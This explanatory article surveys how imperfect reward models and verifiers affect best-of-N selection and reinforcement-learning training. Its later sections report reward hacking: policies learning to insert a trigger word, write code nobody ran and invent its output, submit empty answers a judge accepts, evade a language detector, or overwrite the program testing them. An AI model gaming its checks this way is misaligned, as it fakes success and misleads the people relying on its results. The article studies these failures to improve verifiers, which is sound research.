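Returning the candidate with the highest likelihood ratio, instead of the highest score, would approach 70%, the best any rule based on this score can do. So the lemma still gives the right rule. Best-of-N fails because it selects by score, and a higher score doesn't always mean a higher likelihood ratio.

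In image matching with a known template, that assumption holds because the noise is the same whether or not the template is present. Nothing guarantees it for scorers. The scores of wrong answers could easily be more spread out than those of right answers, since some wrong answers are obvious nonsense and others are polished and persuasive.

Gui and colleagues proved more generally that if errors are Gaussian but their variance depends on true quality, best-of-N converges to the quality level with the largest variance, even if that is the worst one. They also simulated scores with larger errors for worse outputs. In four of six cases, the quality of the selected output had clearly declined by N = 512, and in the worst case it fell well below that of random selection. One of the scorers in those four cases ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

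### Tests on real reward models

To see how often this happens in practice, Gui and colleagues used a public dataset with 32 responses per prompt, written by four language models from 2024. The dataset covers five tasks: mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and Python programming. They tested 13 reward models on each task, which gave 65 pairs. For each pair, they compared the share of correct responses among the four highest-scoring responses with the share among all 32.

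The top four were worse than average in only six pairs, all of them in programming:

| Reward model | Correct–wrong pairs ranked correctly | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 32, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 |
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 |

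Four of these six reward models ranked programs worse than chance, so their ordinary accuracy already indicated a problem. None of the six resembles the worrying theoretical case of a scorer that ranks well overall but fails among the highest-scoring candidates. The highest-scoring wrong programs were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to have valid syntax and a written description of the function.

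The failures depended on which model wrote the code. The four programs that Eurus-7B scored highest were correct 13 points more often than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, but 13 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did.

Gui and colleagues then tested whether the tail statistic could set a useful cap on N. They computed it on half the prompts and, where it was negative, chose the N that performed best on that half. They then measured the gain over N = 32 on the other half. Swapping the halves gave 130 trials, and a cap clearly helped in nine. The statistic separated these nine from the rest with an area under the ROC curve of .983, where 1 is perfect and .5 is chance. Ordinary ranking accuracy reached .972, and the difference is too small to show that either is better. The spread of the highest scores, which requires no labels, did worse than chance at .355.

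Thirty-two responses per prompt were too few to show which kind of error tail real reward models have. In a separate experiment with 256 answers per mathematics problem, accuracy showed no clear decline when the Tulu 3 reward model received both question and answer. When it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and then fell by six points. There was no clear decline when a placeholder replaced the question, so the failure may have come from the change in input format rather than the missing question.

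### Capping or softening the search

A cap on N is simple and can prevent large losses. On the six failing pairs, it raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points compared with always using N = 32. Across all 65 pairs, the average gain was 0.85 points, since most needed no cap. But a cap can't correct a bad ranking; in the unequal-variance example, the best cap gives 59% accuracy, while the same scores could give 70%.

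Soft best-of-N picks the winner at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked. In Gui and colleagues' version, the probability depends on a candidate's rank, and labeled examples determine how strongly. It gained 9.2 points on the failing pairs and 0.7 points overall, so it did about as well as the cap.

More pessimistic rules treat a very high score partly as a sign of error. Gui and colleagues describe two, but lacked the data to test them. The first, by Huang and colleagues, does not perform worse as N grows. The second, Best-of-Tails, varies the degree of pessimism with the shape of the score distribution. It needs no labels, but the score distribution alone doesn't show whether the highest scores belong to correct or wrong answers.

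Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, instead limit how far selection may move away from the model's usual outputs. They divide each output's probability after selection by its original probability, and require the average of this ratio over the selected outputs to be at most β. If 20% of candidates are correct and β is 2, a method may return correct answers at most 60% of the time. With a perfect verifier, best-of-4 returns a correct answer 59% of the time, just within the limit, while best-of-5 would exceed it.

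As β increases, the best permitted accuracy rises, and the gap between it and the accuracy achieved with an imperfect verifier widens at first. The gap may then narrow if the verifier is good enough, and eventually becomes constant. At that point, the accuracy of their rejection-sampling methods equals the share of accepted answers that are correct.

Mukherjee and colleagues express the gap through J, but J alone doesn't determine the final accuracy. All three of these verifiers have a J of .8, and 20% of candidates are correct:

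| False acceptances | False rejections | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 69% |
| 20% | 0% | 56% |

When candidates are cheap, false acceptances do far more damage than false rejections, because another draw can replace a rejected correct answer.

### Dividing a budget between drawing and checking

Developers also have to decide whether to spend more on candidates or on checking them. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, starts from a pass/fail verifier that accepts a share a of candidates, with a share c of all candidates both accepted and correct. Choosing at random among those accepted gives an accuracy of

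(c/a) · [1 − (1 − a)^N].

With false-positive and false-negative rates of 10% and 20% of candidates correct, a is .26 and c is .18. Accuracy is 48% with four candidates and 66% with ten, close to the limit of 69%.

This formula applies to a single problem, and it overestimates success when applied to the average solve rate of problems that differ in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was correct on 27% of its attempts at a set of 128 mathematics problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. With many more samples, 98% of problems had at least one correct answer, but the most common answer was correct only about 43% of the time.

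Iyengar's method, SPLIT, uses a small labeled sample to estimate how hard the problems are, the verifier's error rates and how far mistakes overlap. It then sets the models, the number of candidates and the amount of checking. On new problems, versions of SPLIT came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. No version was best in every setting, and one that did not account for differences in verifier accuracy between tasks lost 2.4 points on software problems.

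More judging raises the limit on accuracy only if it improves the ratio of correct to false acceptances, which is why fixed rules fail. In one experiment, a randomly chosen judge from a pool of eight made each check of a candidate. Using the majority verdict of nine checks instead of a single check raised accuracy with 64 candidates by 4.8 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. It made almost no difference on MATH-500, where a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. There, the majority vote increased acceptance of wrong answers by 5% and of correct ones by only 3%.

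Choosing the highest score also worked on MATH-500 but failed on GPQA. On MATH-500, a score that combined many weak verifiers reached 86% to 93%, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA it reached about 43%, which is lower than the result from a single call to a judge.

A developer also needs new measurements after changing the model that writes the candidates. On a programming benchmark, 1.5% of the wrong programs written by the older model Vicuna-7B passed the standard tests, compared with 31% of those written by GPT-4o. For reward models, resetting the threshold for each model that writes candidates removed a similar effect.

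SPLIT was much better at choosing plans than at forecasting the accuracy of picking the highest-scoring candidate. On software problems, its forecasts from a small sample were off by 3.3 points on average, twice the error of extending a fitted curve. Replacing the measured tails of the score distribution with Gaussian ones turned an overestimate of five points into an underestimate of seven, which fits the theory that the highest scores determine the result.

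### Combining scorers

Combining several scorers can offset their individual errors. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) considers a choice between a correct and a wrong answer, where the margin by which each scorer rates the correct answer above the wrong one follows a Gaussian distribution. If μ is the vector of average margins and Σ is the covariance matrix of the margins, the best weights for combining the scorers are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, which is the formula for the whitened matched filter with scorers in place of pixels.

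If each scorer alone is right 84% of the time, four independent scorers together are right 98% of the time. With a correlation of .4 between their preferences, four together are right 91% of the time, and even an unlimited number would reach only 94%.

Wang and colleagues tested combinations on GSM8K, using four small language models to score answers by how probable each model found them. They used 200 labeled questions to choose the weights, either by maximizing accuracy directly or by estimating Σ⁻¹μ. The table shows accuracy on other questions, averaged over 20 to 200 candidates:

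| Model writing the answers | Random candidate | Best simple best-of-N | Tuned weights | Weights from Σ⁻¹μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% | 76.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% | 83.7% |

Tuned weights beat the best simple method by 1.4 to 3.4 points for three of the four writers. The weights from detection theory never beat the tuned ones, and for Gemma they were no better than picking at random. Wang and colleagues attribute the Gemma result to inverting a nearly singular covariance matrix, where small errors could change the weights greatly.

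Drawing the winner at random instead of taking the top score reduces accuracy when the ranking is good. With the tuned weights, taking the highest combined score was slightly more accurate than drawing in proportion to the exponentiated scores.

A weighted sum is optimal only under the Gaussian model. If the scores of wrong answers vary more than those of right answers, the likelihood ratio also depends on squares and products of the scores, and the highest weighted sum can again belong to a wrong answer.

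### Declining to answer

Best-of-N returns a candidate even when all of them are wrong. If each candidate has a 20% chance of being correct, four independent candidates are all wrong 41% of the time. With a verifier that rejects 10% of correct candidates and accepts 10% of wrong ones, a system that returns an accepted candidate, or a random one if none is accepted, is right 49% of the time. If the system instead returns nothing when the verifier rejects all four, it gives no answer 30% of the time, but 69% of its answers are correct.

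Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad it is to return no answer. Iyengar counts that as a failure, and by that measure a strict verifier can hurt when there are few candidates. With one attempt per software problem, filtering with a verifier reduced the share solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct solutions and there was no second attempt. SPLIT used no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

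Abstaining also lets us limit false alarms again, but as in a search for stars, the limit for each candidate must be stricter when there are more candidates. If a verifier's errors are independent, keeping the chance of passing any of 20 wrong candidates below 5% requires a false-acceptance rate of about 0.26% for each.

A developer can avoid assuming independence by treating the whole batch as one observation. The null hypothesis is then "all 20 candidates are wrong", and the test statistic is the highest score in the batch. With Tong and colleagues' method, 59 held-out batches with no correct candidate are enough to set a threshold that limits false alarms to 5% with 95% confidence. The limit applies only to batches that have no correct candidate and come from the same mix of prompts as the held-out batches. If a batch contains a correct candidate, a wrong one can still outscore it.

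## Training a model against an imperfect scorer

Best-of-N chooses among outputs that a model would have produced anyway, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model. The policy generates several outputs for a prompt, a scorer grades them, and the training algorithm makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. These updates break the Neyman-Pearson lemma's assumption that the distribution of bad outputs stays the same whatever the test accepts.

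Suppose a policy answers correctly 20% of the time. A verifier accepts every correct answer, but it also accepts one kind of wrong answer that makes up 4% of all outputs. It rejects everything else, so its false-acceptance rate is 4/80, or 5%. Training makes the rejected outputs rarer. If they disappear and the other outputs keep their proportions, 83% of outputs will be correct and 17% will be wrong. The false-acceptance rate will then be 100%, because the verifier accepts every wrong answer that remains.

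Training stalls at this point because every output earns the same reward. A much worse outcome is also possible, in which the policy drifts from correct answers to wrong ones that the verifier accepts. The reward does not prevent this because it is the same for both.

### Corrupted rewards and detection games

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward sometimes differs from the true one. In one example, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which earned a high score even though it lost every race.

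"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that no agent can do well in the worst case if there are no limits on how the observed reward can be wrong. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image, in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the errors change so that the agent observes the same rewards as before. The agent therefore acts the same way in both worlds, and the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other.

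Limiting the number of errors doesn't solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues constructed environments in which at most two states (situations the agent can be in) give a wrong reward. If 100 states could be affected, an agent that maximizes observed reward can still lose 99% of the achievable reward, and so can an agent that tries to infer the true rewards. Huber's contamination neighborhoods would not help, because they limit the share of observations that are bad, and an agent that settles in a state with a wrong reward gets all its observations there.

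If at most q states are corrupt, an agent can learn a state's true reward by observing that reward from more than 2q different states and taking a majority vote, or by observing it from a single state known to be safe. Without such observations, the agent can choose at random among all the high-reward states instead of choosing the one with the highest reward. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and good states are common, it loses at most about 6% of the maximum reward this way.

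Researchers in image forensics and security have studied tests that face a deliberate opponent. In Barni and Tondi's *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data* (2013), a tester decides whether a sequence of symbols came from a genuine source, such as a particular camera. An attacker alters a sequence from another source, within a limit on the changes, and tries to get it accepted as genuine (a false acceptance). The null hypothesis is that the sequence is genuine, so the tester limits how often it rejects genuine sequences.

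Suppose the tester looks only at how often each symbol appears. For long sequences, the best rule accepts a sequence if the KL divergence of its symbol frequencies from the genuine ones is below a threshold. This rule is best against every attack, so the tester doesn't need to know the attacker's source. The attacker's best response is to bring the frequencies as close to the genuine ones as the budget allows.

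An attacker who can change enough symbols will defeat the tester however long the sequence is. For example, if genuine sequences contain 50% ones and the attacker's source produces 35%, changing 15% of the symbols makes the frequencies match, so an attacker who can change 20% will succeed. Barni and Tondi call the set of sources that an attacker can disguise this way the indistinguishability region. They also show that the attacker does better when the tester knows the genuine source only from examples.

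*Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (2018) extends the game to attackers who can alter the data under both hypotheses. The indistinguishability region is the same whether the tester fixes a false-alarm rate or minimizes a Bayesian cost. *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (2019) also studies testers with a fixed limit on false alarms, but in games where one side's gain need not equal the other's loss.

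### What a KL penalty can't prevent

Developers often discourage a policy from moving far from the original model during training by subtracting a penalty from the reward, proportional to the KL divergence between the two. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this penalty may not be enough if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. In that case, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence, while their true quality is no better than the original model's.

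For example, suppose an output from the original model has a scoring error above t with probability 1/t² when t is large. One output in 100 million then has an error above 10,000. A policy that produces such outputs one time in 1,000, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by at least 10. Its KL divergence from the original model is about 0.01, compared with 1.4 for best-of-10. If the errors were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, a policy with the same divergence could raise the average error by at most about 0.14.

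Light-tailed errors are much safer. Kwa and colleagues proved that if such errors are independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty leads to policies of ever higher quality. They doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice.

They also acknowledge that their result for heavy tails shows only that bad policies exist, not that training will find them. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed. Starling 7B's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama model were roughly normal. A search for high-scoring inputs found only strings that the Llama model would almost never write. If the model produced the best of these strings 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.

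Pass/fail verdicts avoid the problem of heavy tails because the reward can't exceed 1. A policy can still exploit them with only a small KL penalty if the original model already makes mistakes that the scorer passes. Suppose 5% of the original model's outputs contain a feature that always earns a pass. Including that feature every time requires a KL divergence of log 20, or about 3. With a penalty weight of 0.05, this subtracts only 0.15 from a reward of 1.

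### When the errors are random

A policy can't learn to exploit an error that occurs at random. Suppose the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the output is good or bad. If a share p of the outputs for a prompt are bad, the average reward is

(1 − p)(1 − FR) + p·FA = 1 − FR − pJ,

where FA, FR and J are the judge's two error rates and 1 − FA − FR, as before. Many training algorithms subtract this average from each reward, so that outputs become more likely only if they do better than the others. What remains, on average, is

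- pJ for a good output, and
- −(1 − p)J for a bad one.

A perfect verifier has J = 1, which gives p and −(1 − p). Random errors therefore multiply the learning signal by J, and its direction stays the same as long as J is positive.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, developed this into a theory of how accuracy changes during training. They studied GRPO, a widely used algorithm that also divides by the standard deviation σ of the rewards. In the simplest case, the share of bad outputs changes at the rate

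dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. Bad outputs die out if J is above zero, and take over if it is below zero. If J is exactly zero, the policy drifts without improving. The theory thus predicts that noise with a positive J slows learning but doesn't change the final result.

To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the verdicts at random. Its accuracy on new problems started at 12.8%. After 1,410 training steps, the averages over five runs were:

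| False acceptances | False rejections | J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results change direction at J = 0, as predicted, and even a verifier that rejected 70% of correct programs was useful. But training was too short to show whether the noisy runs would eventually catch up. With a KL penalty, which the experiment left out, Rad and colleagues' equation predicts that they wouldn't, because the policy settles at an accuracy that depends on J.

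At the same J, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections. The early stage of training explains this better than the late stage. When most outputs are bad, false acceptances make the rewards vary more, so dividing by σ shrinks the signal. If 87% of the outputs for every problem were bad, the equation would predict learning 2.3 times as fast with only false rejections as with only false acceptances. For groups of eight outputs, I calculate a smaller advantage of about 25%, because with only false rejections most groups would contain no accepted output and provide no signal. Rad and colleagues link the difference to how fast errors disappear late in training, but their formulas for that stage predict that false rejections do more harm.

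The same equation can be used to choose a scorer's threshold. J is the height of the ROC curve above the diagonal, and it is largest where the curve's slope is 1. In the five-outcome example used to explain the lemma, accepting outcomes 3, 4 and 5 gives a J of .6, compared with .45 for the 5% test. Learning is faster with the looser test if half the outputs are bad, but about 12% faster with the 5% test if 90% are bad, again because of the division by σ. So even with purely random errors, the best threshold for training can change as the policy improves.

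Other experiments found even greater tolerance of noise. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors, including one in which Lv and colleagues reversed every verdict on a random share of questions. When they reversed the verdicts on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% without noise. The policy presumably applied what it learned from the correctly graded questions to the others.

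However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for only 30% of questions, even though J was 0.4. In another study in the review, random flips reduced accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. That study used a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, but not a common safeguard that limits the size of each update.

Results from Qwen models also need cautious interpretation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, which have a J of zero, and 29 from correct ones. Llama models gained little or got worse. The Qwen model improved possibly because it had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 55% of the problems, compared with 4% for Llama-3.1-8B. Lv and colleagues used a related Qwen model on the same benchmark. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen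 model, so the evidence for noise tolerance is narrower than the number of studies suggests.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Real verifiers make many of their mistakes on particular kinds of output. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the effect of such mistakes by adding known flaws to an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, then measured their accuracy on new problems:

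| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything with a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
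| Accepts anything with a certain programming word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The two words had very different effects because of the habits that went with them. Models that learned to use the polite word mostly continued to solve the problem. Those that learned to use the programming word wrote code that nobody ran, invented its output and gave that as the answer.

Egashira and colleagues measured this difference before training by comparing the accuracy of outputs that contained a phrase with that of other outputs. They then trained OLMo3-7B with 51 phrases as triggers. Common phrases that went with wrong answers tended to cause collapse, while phrases that went with correct answers usually made accuracy level off too early. Rare phrases that went with wrong answers tended to disappear and do no harm.

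J did not predict this. One phrase appeared in about 13% of the original model's outputs, so a scorer that accepted every output containing it had an initial J of about .87, but training against it reduced accuracy to 2%. Accepting half of all wrong answers at random gives a J of only .5, yet OLMo reached 87% accuracy. Accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer also did more damage than accepting them on both sides, even though it caused fewer false acceptances at the start.

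Rad and colleagues' theory suggests one way a collapse can happen. When a verifier accepts several kinds of correct solution, GRPO tends to concentrate on whichever was most common at the start. GRPO's updates depend only on the rewards, so if correct solutions are spread over many approaches and one error that the verifier accepts is more common than any of them, the policy could concentrate on that error instead.

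How reliably the exploit worked also mattered. When the programming word triggered a false acceptance only half the time, the models did not learn to exploit it, and training worked almost as well as with a perfect verifier. When it did so 80% of the time, they learned much more slowly, and Qwen's accuracy fell before partly recovering. A likely reason is that correct answers were always rewarded, so solving the problem eventually earned more reward than a trick that sometimes failed. A trick that always works would earn as much reward as a correct answer.

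Policies can also learn to avoid false rejections. Egashira and colleagues tried a verifier that rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected almost all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual.

These experiments used simple problems and artificial flaws, but the main pattern also appeared in a model with 32 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi describe similar failures with real scorers. In one study, a judge scored a certain kind of opening phrase too highly, and 94% of the policy's outputs became a single phrase of that kind. In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers that the judge accepted.

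Many flaws are harder to exploit. In a study of incomplete tests for short programs, false acceptances raised the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems. They also did not become more common over 800 steps. When researchers let eight models overwrite the program that tested them, only two learned to cheat. A developer therefore can't tell from a verifier's error rates alone whether training will fail, because the result also depends on what the policy tends to write.

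### Error rates that drift

A scorer's error rates can change even if the policy never learns to exploit it, because stronger models make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. At the 17% rate, J is positive only if the verifier rejects fewer than 17% of correct answers. It rejected 49% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter.

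Zhou and colleagues compared different models rather than following one through training, so their result doesn't show how quickly a policy would cause such a change. Two other experiments tracked scoring errors during training. In one, the policy's majority answer served as the answer key, and the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the average reward kept rising. In the other, a weak judge graded medical answers on a rubric, and the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65%. That share showed no such trend with a stronger judge.

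Measurements made before training are thus only a rough guide. In one study in the review, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than it was before training, and judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If good and bad outputs were equally common, 81% accuracy would mean a J of .62, which would be ample according to the theory for random errors.

### Correcting, hardening and checking scorers

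If a developer knows the error rates, one correction is to replace each reward r with

(r − FA) / J.

The corrected reward averages 1 for good outputs and 0 for bad ones, but it also has a higher variance, by a factor of about 11 when J is .3. GRPO's normalization would cancel the correction, so developers have to apply the correction after normalizing. Egashira and colleagues regard one such method, by Cai and colleagues, as effectively a change in the learning rate.

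Another version of Cai and colleagues' method needs only the false-rejection rate, which it estimates during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small second verifier. When the verifier rejected certain answer formats, Gupta and Joshi report a score of 31.2 with this correction and 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, the gains were between 1.2 and 2.8 points. The correction failed when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, even with the true error rates.

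Neither version has a published test against exploitable errors, and the formula gives little reason to expect either to work. A bad output that always passes gets the same corrected reward as a correct answer, even if the average error rates are known exactly.

Li and colleagues hardened judges by searching for inputs that fooled them, then training them to reject those inputs. According to Gupta and Joshi, this reduced the average number of false acceptances during policy training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it. But a new search found other inputs that the hardened judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. The training experiments used only one combination of policy and judge.

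More accurate verifiers can bring surprisingly small gains. One verifier classified answers far more accurately than a standard rule-based checker, but training with it raised the policy's accuracy by only 0.8 points. A small model that rechecked the answers a rule had rejected added 2.6 to 2.8 points, mainly by correcting false rejections. The study did not report how many wrong answers the small model accepted.

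Egashira and colleagues instead used a perfect verifier for some of the training steps. Using it every tenth step was enough in cases where the flawed verifier alone made accuracy level off early, but preventing collapse from the programming word required it every second step. The policy usually kept using the word and learned to combine it with correct answers, so the flawed verifier still accepted everything and the perfect one provided the useful signal. This fits Everitt and colleagues' finding that an agent can learn true rewards if some of its observations are known to be safe, but few real tasks have a perfect verifier.

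*Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) takes an approach closer to Neyman and Pearson's. Its method accepts each verdict, consults a second verifier or discards the verdict before it can influence training. The developer chooses the rule for these decisions from a fixed set, using labeled examples to certify that no more than a stated share of the accepted verdicts push the policy in the wrong direction. This share differs from a false-alarm rate because it measures errors among the verdicts the method uses rather than among all bad outputs.

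A small Qwen model was trained on school mathematics problems, with a limit of 8% on the share of harmful verdicts among those used. Training used 41% of the verdicts, 7% of which were harmful, and verification used 16% more resources than usual. The limit held in 57 of 60 runs with several kinds of noise, including errors correlated between verifiers. The tests did not include errors that the policy could learn to trigger.

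The certificate expires when the policy or verifier changes. This is the right response to drift, but it requires many labels. If a developer compares 20 rules and wants 95% confidence in the 8% limit, then by Hu and colleagues' formula, certifying a rule that uses 41% of verdicts, 5% of which are harmful, takes about 23,000 labeled outputs. A policy can change substantially within a few hundred training steps, and the developer would then need a new set.
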